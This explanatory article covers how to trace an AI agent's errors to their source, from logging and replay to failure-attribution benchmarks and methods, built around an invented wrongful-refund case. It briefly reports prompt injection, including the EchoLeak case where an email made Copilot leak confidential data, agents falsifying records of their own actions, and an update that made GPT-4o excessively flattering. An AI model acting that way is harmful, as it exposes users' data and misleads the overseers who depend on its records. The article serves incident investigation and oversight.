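# Tracing an AI system's error to its source, correcting it and sharing the correction

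## What it means to trace an AI error to its source

Tracing an AI error to its source means identifying what caused a bad result, in the AI system or around it, precisely enough that somebody can correct it. The work borrows from accident investigation and software debugging. It is harder than ordinary debugging because modern AI systems learn most of their behaviour from data rather than following instructions an engineer wrote.

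In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers. A customer asks for a refund on a £240 coat that arrived 45 days ago. The shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery, or for 60 days to members of its paid loyalty scheme. The agent finds the line "account: active" in her record, writes that she is a member and so has 60 days, and refunds her. But she is not a member, and an active account means only that she can log in.

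Several things could count as the source of the error here. The agent misread the customer record, and it wrongly inferred that someone with an account was a member. That inference may have come from a faulty association inside the network, which training would have formed, perhaps on thousands of shop web pages where account holders and members are the same people. These explanations can all be true, because they describe the same mistake at different levels. Someone might reasonably blame the shop instead, for labeling its records badly.

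### Models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), an interview with a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explains the process in plain terms. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and feeds the lists into a network of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes some numbers, multiplies and adds them, applies a threshold and passes on a new number. The network's final output is the list of scores. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many systems pick at random among the high-scoring tokens, so the same question can get different answers.

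The weights are the numbers that determine what the network computes, and they are set by training. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, and unlike the weights, they change with each input. Because every customer uses the same weights, a fault in them can recur in any copy of the model whenever a similar case comes up. A misleading line in one customer's record does damage only where an agent reads it.

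During training, a program shows the network a stretch of text, compares its scores with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights so that the right word would have scored a little higher. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then usually train the model further on ratings of its answers, from people or from other models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that ratings can teach the wrong lesson, since users may reward an agreeable answer over a correct one. Training that made the model too ready to say yes is therefore another possible cause of the error in the refund case.

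An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and receiving the results. The shop's agent has two tools, a customer database and a payment system. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, assembles the model's input and passes its commands to the tools. Each action or message is a step, and the ordered record of everything the agent read, wrote and did in one run is a trajectory. Many current models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The shop agent's chain of thought includes the remark that the customer is a member.

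The refund took three or four steps. Real trajectories may run to dozens or even hundreds, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), and a single early decision may cause the task to fail because later steps build on it. *HPFA* (2026), a paper on locating such mistakes, describes errors spreading from one component to the next, until the visible failure is some distance from the step where the first error occurred.

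### Why a learned network is unlike ordinary software

When an ordinary program goes wrong, an engineer can step through the code line by line to find the cause. The program often throws an exception (an error signal that halts it unless other code handles the signal) at the point of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts this with agents, which can fail silently. The refund agent sent the money and closed the conversation without raising an error, and its log looks like the record of a successful task.

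There is also no line of code to find. Developers choose the network's design, the data and the training procedure, but the mechanisms form on their own during training. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who says these systems are "grown more than they are built". An engineer with access can read every weight in the network, but there are billions of them and they aren't labelled. The engineer can't search them for the rule about loyalty members, because nobody wrote one.

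Asking the model is not a reliable way round this. Batson tells Frazier and colleagues about a test in which Anthropic's researchers had a small model add two numbers and then explain how it did so. The model described the method children learn at school, in which they carry the one. But one path through the network had actually worked out the last digit while others estimated the rough size of the answer, and the network had combined the results. The model had learned to give the school explanation because its training text is full of people describing addition that way, and it had separately learned a way of adding. An engineer can learn how ordinary software works by reading its source code, because that code is what the machine executes. A language model's account of itself is not guaranteed to describe what it computed, so the shop would learn less than it hoped by asking its agent why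 it paid.

Still, much of any agent is ordinary software and fails as other software does. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally consults a customer's order history but gives generic advice when it hits the database's request limit. Conventional debugging would find that fault. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), which uses language models to judge failed runs, instructs them that the fault may lie in a broken environment, a bad tool or a dropped instruction, and that such a fault counts as external to the model even if the agent also handled it clumsily. This instruction is sensible because a judge that sees only the agent's words will tend to look for the fault there.

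### Four levels at which to look

Investigators can look for a cause in the agent's steps, its written reasoning, the network's internal computation or the training data. The table shows how each applies to the refund.

| Level | What investigators examine | A possible finding | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's steps | The trajectory | The agent took an active account for a membership | Reword the line in the record and run the agent again from that step |
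| The written reasoning | The chain of thought | The sentence that gives her 60 days | Replace the sentence and let the agent continue |
| The internal computation | Activations, and the weights behind them | An association between accounts and memberships | Overwrite the activations that carry it and see whether the agent still pays |
| The training data | Training texts and ratings | Shop pages that treat the two as the same | Train again without those pages, or estimate what would happen |

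Separate groups of researchers developed much of the methodology for tracing errors. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare methods that attribute a model's behaviour to its inputs, its internal components and its training data, and argue that all three use the same few techniques. The most direct is to alter something and measure how the output changes. A researcher might hide a word in the input, or leave out a training example and train the whole model again. Retraining for every example in a large data set takes far too much computation, so most methods that attribute behaviour to training data are approximations.

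Access to the levels also varies. A business that rents its model from an AI company can keep the trajectory and perhaps the chain of thought, but it usually cannot see the activations, and the training data stays with the developer. In practice, this strongly affects how deep an investigation goes.

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes differently, into system factors such as training and scaffolding, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and what they call cognitive errors, which are failures to take in information, understand it, decide or act. The cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but it arises from the system and contextual factors. They take this idea of a "chain of causes" from the study of human error in fields like aviation, and it helps keep an investigation from stopping at the first visible mistake.

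### The counterfactual test

The standard way to show that the line in the record caused the refund is a counterfactual test, which means changing the suspected cause, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the failure disappears. The shop could return the agent to the moment before it read the record, change "account: active" to "login enabled", and let it run on. If the agent now refuses the refund, the wording made the difference. If it still grants the refund, the cause is something else, perhaps a miscount of the days.

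Choosing the change takes some care. If the shop had written "member: no" instead, it would have given the agent the right answer, and a refusal would have proved little about the old wording.

Chance needs care too. Because the model picks words partly at random, one rerun proves little, and the honest comparison is between two rates:

effect = (share of unchanged reruns that fail) − (share of changed reruns that fail)

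Suppose the agent pays wrongly in 18 of 20 reruns with the old wording and in 2 of 20 with the new. The effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the wording is plainly a cause. If the agent still paid wrongly in 15 of 20 reruns with the new wording, the effect would be only 0.15, which could easily be due to chance with so few runs.

Much published work on agent failures takes the easier approach of reading the transcript and naming the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that labelling a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. This is a practical concern, since *From Features to Actions* (2026) scored agents' runs against a checklist of behaviours and found that breaches of correct tool use can also occur in successful runs. On an airline customer-service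 benchmark, the strongest sign of failure was inconsistent tracking of the state of the task. That is a good place to start looking, but it is only a correlation, so someone still has to change the suspected cause and run the agent again to test it.

Too many things pass the test, a problem lawyers know well. In English negligence law, the question is whether the damage would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and the encyclopedia article *Causation in English law* notes that courts must then tell a cause from a mere precondition. The shop would have kept its £240 if the customer had never written in, but her message was not an error. Research on agents considers only mistakes, and usually looks for the decisive error, which *DCFA* (2026) describes as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. The test can also miss real causes, because if two faults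 would each have produced the failure alone, correcting only one of them doesn't prevent it.

### Cause, remedy and blame

Even when the cause of a failure is known, there may be several places to correct it. Suppose the reruns show that the agent takes "account: active" to mean that the customer is a member. The shop could relabel the record. It could also have the payment system itself check membership before any payout after day 30, which would take a few lines of ordinary code and stop this kind of refund even when the agent errs for some other reason. Or the developer could retrain the model. Only retraining changes the association in the network, which might otherwise cause errors in a task that doesn't involve the payment system, but it is the slowest of these remedies and the hardest to check.

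Ezell and colleagues likewise point out that different people can apply different remedies to the same failure. Their example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent obeys them. If an agent leaks private data this way, its developer can filter incoming text better, and somebody else can block the malicious sites.

Evidence about what caused an error only partly settles who is to blame. To succeed in negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, as well as that the breach caused the harm. Even if the shop, the firm that set up the agent and the developer of the model all contributed to the refund, a court could find only one of them liable, or none.

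Aviation's rules separate finding the causes of an accident from assigning blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, governs accident investigations. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the sole objective of these investigations is to help prevent future accidents, without regard to blame or liability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) sets the same objective for Europe. It defines causes broadly, as "actions, omissions, events, conditions, or a combination thereof", and adds that identifying them does not imply fault. Courts may still apportion blame, but in separate proceedings. The investigating state must also make its final report public, within twelve months if possible, according to *Accident Investigation*, a fact sheet from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

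The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is a well-known early statement of a similar ambition for AI. Its 23 principles came out of a conference that year and have since gathered 5,720 signatures. Principle 7, "Failure Transparency", reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." This principle is about the cause of the harm, and Principle 9 covers responsibility. A 2016 British Standards guide had emphasized responsibility. According to the summary that Roger Clarke reproduces, people should be able to find out who is responsible for a given robot and its behavior. A register of owners can meet that requirement without anyone understanding why the robot acted as it did.

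The Asilomar wording drew criticism almost at once. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (Hibbard, 2017) called principle 7 and the next principle, on judicial decisions, "much too narrow", since many actions of advanced systems would be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. The objection is reasonable, because an inquiry that begins with harm needs somebody to notice the harm, and the shop may never notice one wrong refund among thousands of correct ones. The principle also provides no method for finding the cause. Nine years later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

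Aviation does supply an order of work. The EU regulation describes an investigation as gathering and analysing information, drawing conclusions about causes or contributing factors, and then making safety recommendations where appropriate. For an AI system, the equivalent is to record what happened, locate the fault, correct it, check the correction and share it with others who run similar systems. Checking should be a separate stage because a change to a network can break behaviour that nobody meant to change. The shop would therefore have to rerun refunds that the agent used to get right as well as the one it got wrong. Recording has to come first because the shop can't go back to the run or test a counterfactual without the customer record as the agent saw it, the instructions and the version of the model in use that day.

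## Recording a decision so that it can be reconstructed

An adequate record lets someone who wasn't watching work out what the agent received, what it did, and what it would have done if one thing had been different. The shop's payment log would not be enough, because it would show that £240 went to a customer on a certain date but not why. The table lists the items in a fuller record and, for each one, the question about the refund that nobody could answer without it.

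| Item | What nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Does the shop still run the model that made the mistake? |
| Full prompt and context | Did the agent ever receive the 30-day rule? |
| Retrieved documents | Did it read the current refund policy or an old copy? |
| Tool calls and results | Did the database return "account: active", or did the agent invent the line? |
| Reasoning text | Did the agent take her for a member or miscount the days? |
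| Sampling settings | Was the payment a rare pick, or what the model does nearly every time? |
| Messages between agents | If a second agent had looked up her membership, which of the two made the mistake? |

Some of these items are easy to record badly. The scaffolding may shorten or summarise old messages before it sends them to the model, so the record needs the exact text the model received, not just the template and the parts that filled it. A link to the refund policy leads to the current version, so the shop has to keep a copy of the policy as it was at the time. The name of a model version helps only while the developer still has the weights. Ordinary code that the agent can't alter should write the record, because agents have sometimes falsified records of their own actions.

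### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues use their three classes of cause to list what investigators need. For system factors, they ask for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), logs from the scaffolding, technical documentation and a log of changes to each version. For contextual factors, they ask for the user's prompts, outside material such as web pages, and details of the tools, including any errors and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For cognitive errors, they ask for the model's reasoning text, responses and actions, which also bear on the other two classes. They also ask for random seeds and access to the model, mainly to reconstruct the incident.

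The change log can be important for finding the cause of an error. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company wrote that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused this in combination. An investigator who didn't know what had changed could hardly have formed that hypothesis.

The scheme seems too strict in treating user prompts and outside material as evidence of contextual factors only. These inputs are also evidence of cognitive errors, because nobody can show that the shop's agent misread the customer record without seeing the record.

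Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since addressed. A prompt injection in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. An outsider can't tell from the public advisories whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two faults would probably need different corrections. To determine which one occurred, investigators would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text. They would also need the change log to judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate.

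### How much a full record helps

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured what investigators lose when a log records what agents wrote but not what they received. They first examined 184 failed runs from Who&When, an earlier collection with output-only logs, and judged that in at least 21% of them developers could not reliably locate the failure.

TraceElephant is a collection of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. A small program sat between each system and its language model, forwarded every request and stored the request and the reply. This captured the complete input to every step without changing the agents' code. The collection also includes the results of tool calls and metadata such as the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design.

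Three experienced developers read the complete traces and labelled the component and step responsible for each failure. They chose the step at which failure became inevitable, so if a checking agent should have caught an earlier mistake and didn't, they labelled the checking agent's step. GPT-4o, a language model, then had to identify the same component and step with different parts of the traces hidden.

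| What the model could consult | Correct agent or component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues' headline result is that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%. This is the relative gain in finding the faulty step, where accuracy rose from 17% to 30%. The relative gain in finding the responsible agent was 22%. They conclude that finding the step is more sensitive to missing information, but the gains are almost equal in percentage points, at 13 for the step and 12 for the agent.

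Seventeen per cent is better than guessing, since *ReCast* (2026), a later paper that uses 175 of these runs, counts an average of 25.1 candidate steps in each. But even when the model could see everything, it named the right step in only 30% of cases, and the researchers had given it the correct answer to the task or the test results. Without that help it found 26% of the steps. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do better, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the absolute scores. They suggest that a developer who can add only one thing to an output-only log should add the inputs.

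### Why the same input can give a different output

With a complete record, the shop can try a replay, which means running the agent again from a recorded point, with or without a change. Even an unchanged replay may not reproduce the refund. Setting the temperature to zero turns off random sampling, so the program always picks the highest-scoring token, but in practice the output can still vary.

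Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost to rounding because it is so small compared with the number it is added to. A network performs an enormous number of additions, and tiny differences in rounding can affect the final scores. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference may change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues a different text.

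The order of addition changes because of other customers' requests. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the processor busy. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same outputs. It also points out that the calculations in a language model's normal operation don't depend on the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed for the variation. The variation looks random to a customer, who can't see who else is using the server.

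The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

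That split was harmless, but an agent acts on what it writes, so a similar split could change what it does. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect the accuracy of the final answer. It also finds that the batch size and the number and version of the graphics processors can affect the output.

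### Exact replay and repeated sampling

Exact replay is possible but slower. In the lab's speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs with standard software and 55 seconds with the fixed-order kernels. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software. The lab had made little effort to optimise the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for serving models, builds on this work.

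To be able to reproduce an answer later, the operator has to use fixed-order kernels from the start. If the original run used ordinary kernels, switching afterwards gives a repeatable answer, but it may not be the answer the customer got. This slows every run, including the vast majority that nobody will ever investigate. The operator also has to preserve the weights, the hardware type, the software versions and any random seed.

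When a replay reaches a tool call, it should return the recorded reply instead of calling the tool again. The customer's database record may have changed since then, and repeating the payment call would send another £240. If a changed prompt leads the agent to make a call it didn't make the first time, such as asking for her order history, there is no recorded reply to return, and the shop needs a test copy of the database.

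Most investigations do not need exact replay. A counterfactual test only compares the failure rates of two versions, so twenty ordinary reruns of each may be enough. An investigator who has the weights can also study the network's internal computation without exact replay. Feeding the recorded text back through the network gives nearly the same activations, because the words are fixed and only the rounding differs.

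Chen and colleagues used inexact replay to help identify the step where a run went wrong. Their method proposed up to three suspect steps. For each one, it reran the system to that step, changed the input to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and checked the next three steps. They left the temperature at 0.3, so some randomness remained. Accuracy in identifying the mistaken step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. They stopped after three steps because chance variation builds up over longer stretches. The method therefore checks whether the agent's behaviour improves over those steps, but doesn't establish that the whole task would have succeeded.

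Rare errors are harder to reproduce by rerunning the system. If a mistake occurs in 8 runs out of 1,000, as often as the "New York City" answer, the chance that twenty reruns all miss it is 0.992²⁰, or about 85%. The shop would need roughly 370 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An exact replay would show it the first time. Another approach, which takes less computation, is to start from the recorded text just after the suspected mistake and test whether correcting it prevents the failure. This can establish what the mistake led to, but not why the model made it.

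### From flight recorders to legal duties

The idea of building such a record into the machine predates today's agents. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. They argued that investigators would need it to discover how and why a robot caused an accident. In 2021, Winfield described on Robohub his first steps in programming a software version, which he called conceptually very simple.

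Sensor readings and movements are simple to record. According to Genethique's report of Winfield's remarks, the box was also meant to record the basis of the robot's decisions. That is much harder with a learned network, which has no written rules to log. The nearest substitute is the network's reasoning text, which may not accurately describe how it reached the decision.

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging for high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in education and employment. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers,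 the organisations that use the systems.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. For systems that form part of regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues. For machinery, the Commission must add separate rules to the EU's machinery regulation.

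A system could comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act and still leave investigators short of evidence. The article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" but doesn't specifically require logs of prompts, reasoning text or sampling settings. The Act lists the required log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification. Article 12 also covers only high-risk systems, and a shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as one.

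### Privacy, cost and secrecy

Storage is the easiest objection to answer. A log that saves every input in full grows quickly because each call to the model usually resends the whole history. If each of 30 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the run contains 30,000 tokens of text, but the inputs add up to 465,000. Storing each message once, with a list of the messages that each step received, removes most of the repetition. Activations take far more space than text. A network with 80 layers that each produce 8,192 two-byte numbers would generate about 1.3 megabytes per token, so it makes more sense to keep the text and recompute the activations when needed.

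Privacy is a more serious problem. The refund record contains a customer's name, her purchases and whatever else she told the agent, and a breach of the log would expose all of it. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using public test tasks and a browser with no personal history. They suggest redacting sensitive fields or replacing them with hashes, codes computed from the original text. A hash can confirm that two texts match, but it can't replace the original text when someone reruns the agent. Replacing the customer's name with an invented one would usually disrupt a replay less than blanking out her whole record.

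Ezell and colleagues propose a reasonable compromise in which an incident report contains a redacted log and the developer keeps the full one for investigators who ask. For trade secrets such as scaffolding code or the model itself, investigators could work on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. This protects the secrets but makes the findings harder for outsiders to check. Companies may also hesitate to keep detailed logs while their liability is unclear, since the logs could be used as evidence against them.

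How long to keep the full log depends on how long failures take to be discovered. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the developer extends when an incident needs investigation, with longer storage for agents that handle purchases or financial decisions. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. If the shop discovered the wrong refund in a quarterly audit, the 30 days would already have passed. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default, so those customers would have to rely on their own logs.

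## Finding the step where an AI agent went wrong

With a full record of a failed run, an investigator can look for the agent and step that caused the failure, which researchers call failure attribution. For the refund, this would take a minute because the run has only a few steps and one obvious mistake. Longer runs contain many mistakes, most of which don't matter. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, marked every mistake in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. One mistake in each run was critical. Agents later repaired 62% of the others. Another 7% did no harm, as when an agent counted two search results instead of four and no later decision depended on the number. The remaining 31% lasted to the end of the run.

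### What counts as the decisive error

An investigator facing seven or eight real mistakes needs a rule for choosing one. Much of the field uses the definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which covers systems where one agent acts at each step. Let τ be the trajectory and Z(τ) its outcome, which is 1 if the task failed and 0 if it succeeded. An intervention replaces the action at step t with a correct one and so produces a changed trajectory, τ′(t). Step t is a decisive error if

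Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(t)) = 0

Several steps may pass this test, so the definition picks the earliest:

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(t)) = 0

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. In the refund run, opening the customer's record was not a mistake. The first mistake that passes is the step where the agent wrote that she was a member. The payment also passes, because the agent could still have stopped there, but it comes later.

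Once the mistaken action is replaced, the later steps in the record can't stay as they were, because they responded to the mistake. The definition adjusts them so that they are correct too. Taken literally, this means that correcting almost any mistake would make the task succeed. Suppose an agent misspells a name in a search at step 4, notices and searches again at step 5, and then misreads a table at step 20. If someone corrects step 4 and assumes that everything afterwards goes right, the task succeeds. The misspelling would count as the decisive error because it is the earliest mistake, even though it was harmless. People who label failed runs avoid this result by judging which mistake really led to the failure.

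*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) words the definition differently, so that the run continues from the corrected step. This version is better because we could test it by rerunning the agents from that step. But agents can make new mistakes after the correction, so reruns would give a success rate rather than a single 0 or 1.

Even so, most labels and methods involve no rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite AgentLocate, a method published in 2026. According to its own description, its judge "does not execute" the counterfactual and instead reasons over the log.

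### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* also introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team of agents, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average 52 steps, with a maximum of 130. The tasks are mostly questions that require web searches, files or calculations.

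Experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per run, and were uncertain about 15–30% of them. A method that disagrees with a label may therefore be right, and even a good method is unlikely to score close to 100%.

The paper tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake. The all-at-once method gives the model the whole log and prompts it for the agent and step at fault. The step-by-step method reveals the log one step at a time and prompts the model after each step to judge whether the decisive mistake has just happened. Binary search prompts the model to pick the half of the log that contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step remains, which takes six prompts for a 64-step run.

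The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. The all-at-once method named the agent more accurately, which the paper attributes to its wider view of what each agent did. Reading incrementally was better for finding the step, because models struggle to find one detail in a long text. Naming the agent is also easier because a run has four to six agents on average but may have dozens of steps.

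### Following the links between steps

The step that caused a failure often looks less suspicious than the steps after it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* gives an example from Who&When in which a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page. The agent then tries to recover, and these later steps are more visibly wrong than the click. A judge that scores each step separately will tend to choose one of them as the cause.

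One family of methods deals with this by mapping which steps used the results of which others. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, build such a map in several stages:

1. A language model works out the conventions of the log, such as how a tool request and its result look, and ordinary code then links each request to its result.
2. The method divides a long run into segments. The model reads each segment in full alongside summaries of the rest, and adds a link wherever a later step used something from an earlier one.
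3. The model lists the steps that may conflict with the task.
4. It traces where each suspect step got its information and what later steps did with the result.
5. A final call to the model compares the suspects. It considers whether a correct alternative was possible at each one and whether taking it would have rescued the run.

In one Who&When task, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. An agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table of rankings at step 12, an agent called Assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the system gave its answer of five at step 19. DeFA links these steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The answer was wrong, and any of the three steps might have caused the error. The table from step 12 correctly shows *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but at step 16 Assistant left it out and included *Wonder Woman 1984*, the film just below it. With *Demon Slayer*,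 the count is six. DeFA therefore attributes the error to step 16, which matches the human label.

To test whether the links matter, Deng and colleagues removed them from the final comparison but kept the same suspect steps and evidence. The share of runs in which the method found the right step fell from 53% to 40%. This is good evidence that the links help the judge choose, but weaker evidence about causation, since a model drew many of the links and another call to the model generated the hypothetical correction.

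*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar map but gives each link a type. A step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it, lead nowhere or introduce a new error. If a later step corrected a mistake, FALAT can rule out that mistake as the cause. Before the model reads any steps, FALAT has it describe how the task should go, so that the agents' mistaken reasoning doesn't shape its expectations. FALAT also defines a cause a little more broadly, as the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed, because correcting a single step may not be enough.

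### Checking explicit rules

Another approach is to write down rules that a correct run should obey and look for the steps that break them. *AgentRx* (2026) generates such rules, which it calls constraints. Each constraint has a trigger, which specifies the steps it applies to, such as every call to a certain tool or every message from a certain agent. It also has a check, which is either a short Python function or a question for a language model. A judge then receives the list of violations and names the decisive step.

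The shop might use two constraints. The first would check at every payment that the customer is within 30 days of delivery, or within 60 and listed as a member in the database. The second would check, whenever the agent says somebody is a member, that a database result confirms it. In the refund run, the first would flag the payment and the second would flag the false statement that came before it. A judge given only the payment violation would probably blame the wrong step, so the method depends on having the right constraints and checking them accurately. In tests by Deng and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, AgentRx found between 36% and 40% of the labelled steps in Who&When.

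A broken rule may have no lasting effect, because agents repair many of their own mistakes. TRAJDEBUG, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, therefore follows each mistake through the rest of the run. The model must first quote both the mistaken text and the instruction or result it contradicts, and the method discards any reported mistake without both quotations. It then groups repeated appearances of the same mistake and looks for evidence that an agent corrected it. The method keeps a corrected mistake only if the recovery took more than half the run. It keeps an uncorrected one if it caused an irreversible change, such as a wrong order, or if its effects are visible in later steps or the final result. A judge then chooses from the remaining mistakes. Requiring quotations is sensible because a person can check them quickly, though an omission may be hard to quote.

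### Comparing repeated runs

Software engineers have long located faults by comparing the parts of a program that run when a test fails with those that run when it passes, a technique called spectrum-based fault localisation. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents in a method called Famas. According to Deng and colleagues, Famas estimates how suspicious each action is from the variation across repeated runs of the same task.

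A common formula from ordinary software shows the principle:

suspicion = F / √(N × (F + P))

Here N is the number of failed runs, F is the number of those that contain the action, and P is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose the shop gives an agent the same request 20 times, and the agent fails in 12 runs and succeeds in 8. It opens the customer's record, a harmless step, in all 20 runs, so that action scores 12 / √(12 × 20), or 0.77. It wrongly calls the customer a member in 11 of the failed runs and one of the successful ones, so that action scores higher, at 11 / √(12 × 12), or 0.92.

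But the wrongful payment, which is the failure itself, scores a perfect 1 because it occurs in all 12 failed runs and in no successful one. The formula doesn't distinguish causes from consequences, so an investigator would need to consider the order of the actions as well. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded messages count as the same action, a problem that doesn't arise with lines of code. And if the agent fails every time, there are no successful runs to compare, so every action that always occurs, including the lookup and the payment, scores 1.

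### Training a model to find the step

A language model can also learn the task from examples, but it needs many failed runs with the decisive step marked, and people are slow to mark them, as Who&When shows. *AgenTracer* (2025) creates the labels automatically, using runs from six multi-agent systems on six sets of tasks. For a failed run, it tries correcting steps to find the one whose correction makes the run succeed. For a successful run, it inserts a fault at a chosen step and keeps the example if the run then fails, so the decisive error is already known. The researchers used the resulting labelled runs, more than 2,000 in all, to train a fairly small model, with 8 billion weights, by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers.

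On Who&When, this model found 37% of the mistaken steps in the algorithm-generated runs and 21% in the hand-crafted ones, according to figures that Rafi and colleagues reproduce. This compares well with the larger models of its time, given the model's small size. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, raises an objection to AgenTracer's labels. AgenTracer regenerates the whole run after inserting a fault, so the steps before the fault may also change, and the failure may then have a different cause. Neither paper reports how often this happens.

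Artificial mistakes may also differ from natural ones. StepFinder, another trained method, learns from runs that its developers deliberately corrupted. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* tested it on the two parts of Who&When, where it found only 16% and 13% of the mistaken steps.

That paper, from October 2026, proposes a method called SOAP that learns from real failed runs without knowing which step was at fault. It feeds each run through an open language model and averages the activations over each step's words, so that every step becomes one list of numbers. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the main patterns in these lists describe ordinary behaviour. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, ranks the patterns by strength, and SOAP keeps a band of them. It gives each step a first score that is high when the step shows little of those patterns:

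first score = 1 / (average squared match with the patterns + a tiny constant)

SOAP then passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps. Language models have a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each word draws on the words before it. SOAP uses the attention between steps to estimate which earlier ones a later step relied on:

final score = first score + γ × (weighted average of the first scores of later steps)

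The weights in the average come from attention, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the later steps count. The step with the highest final score is the answer. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, this second stage raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on the algorithm-generated runs, but only by about one percentage point, to 34%, on the hand-crafted runs.

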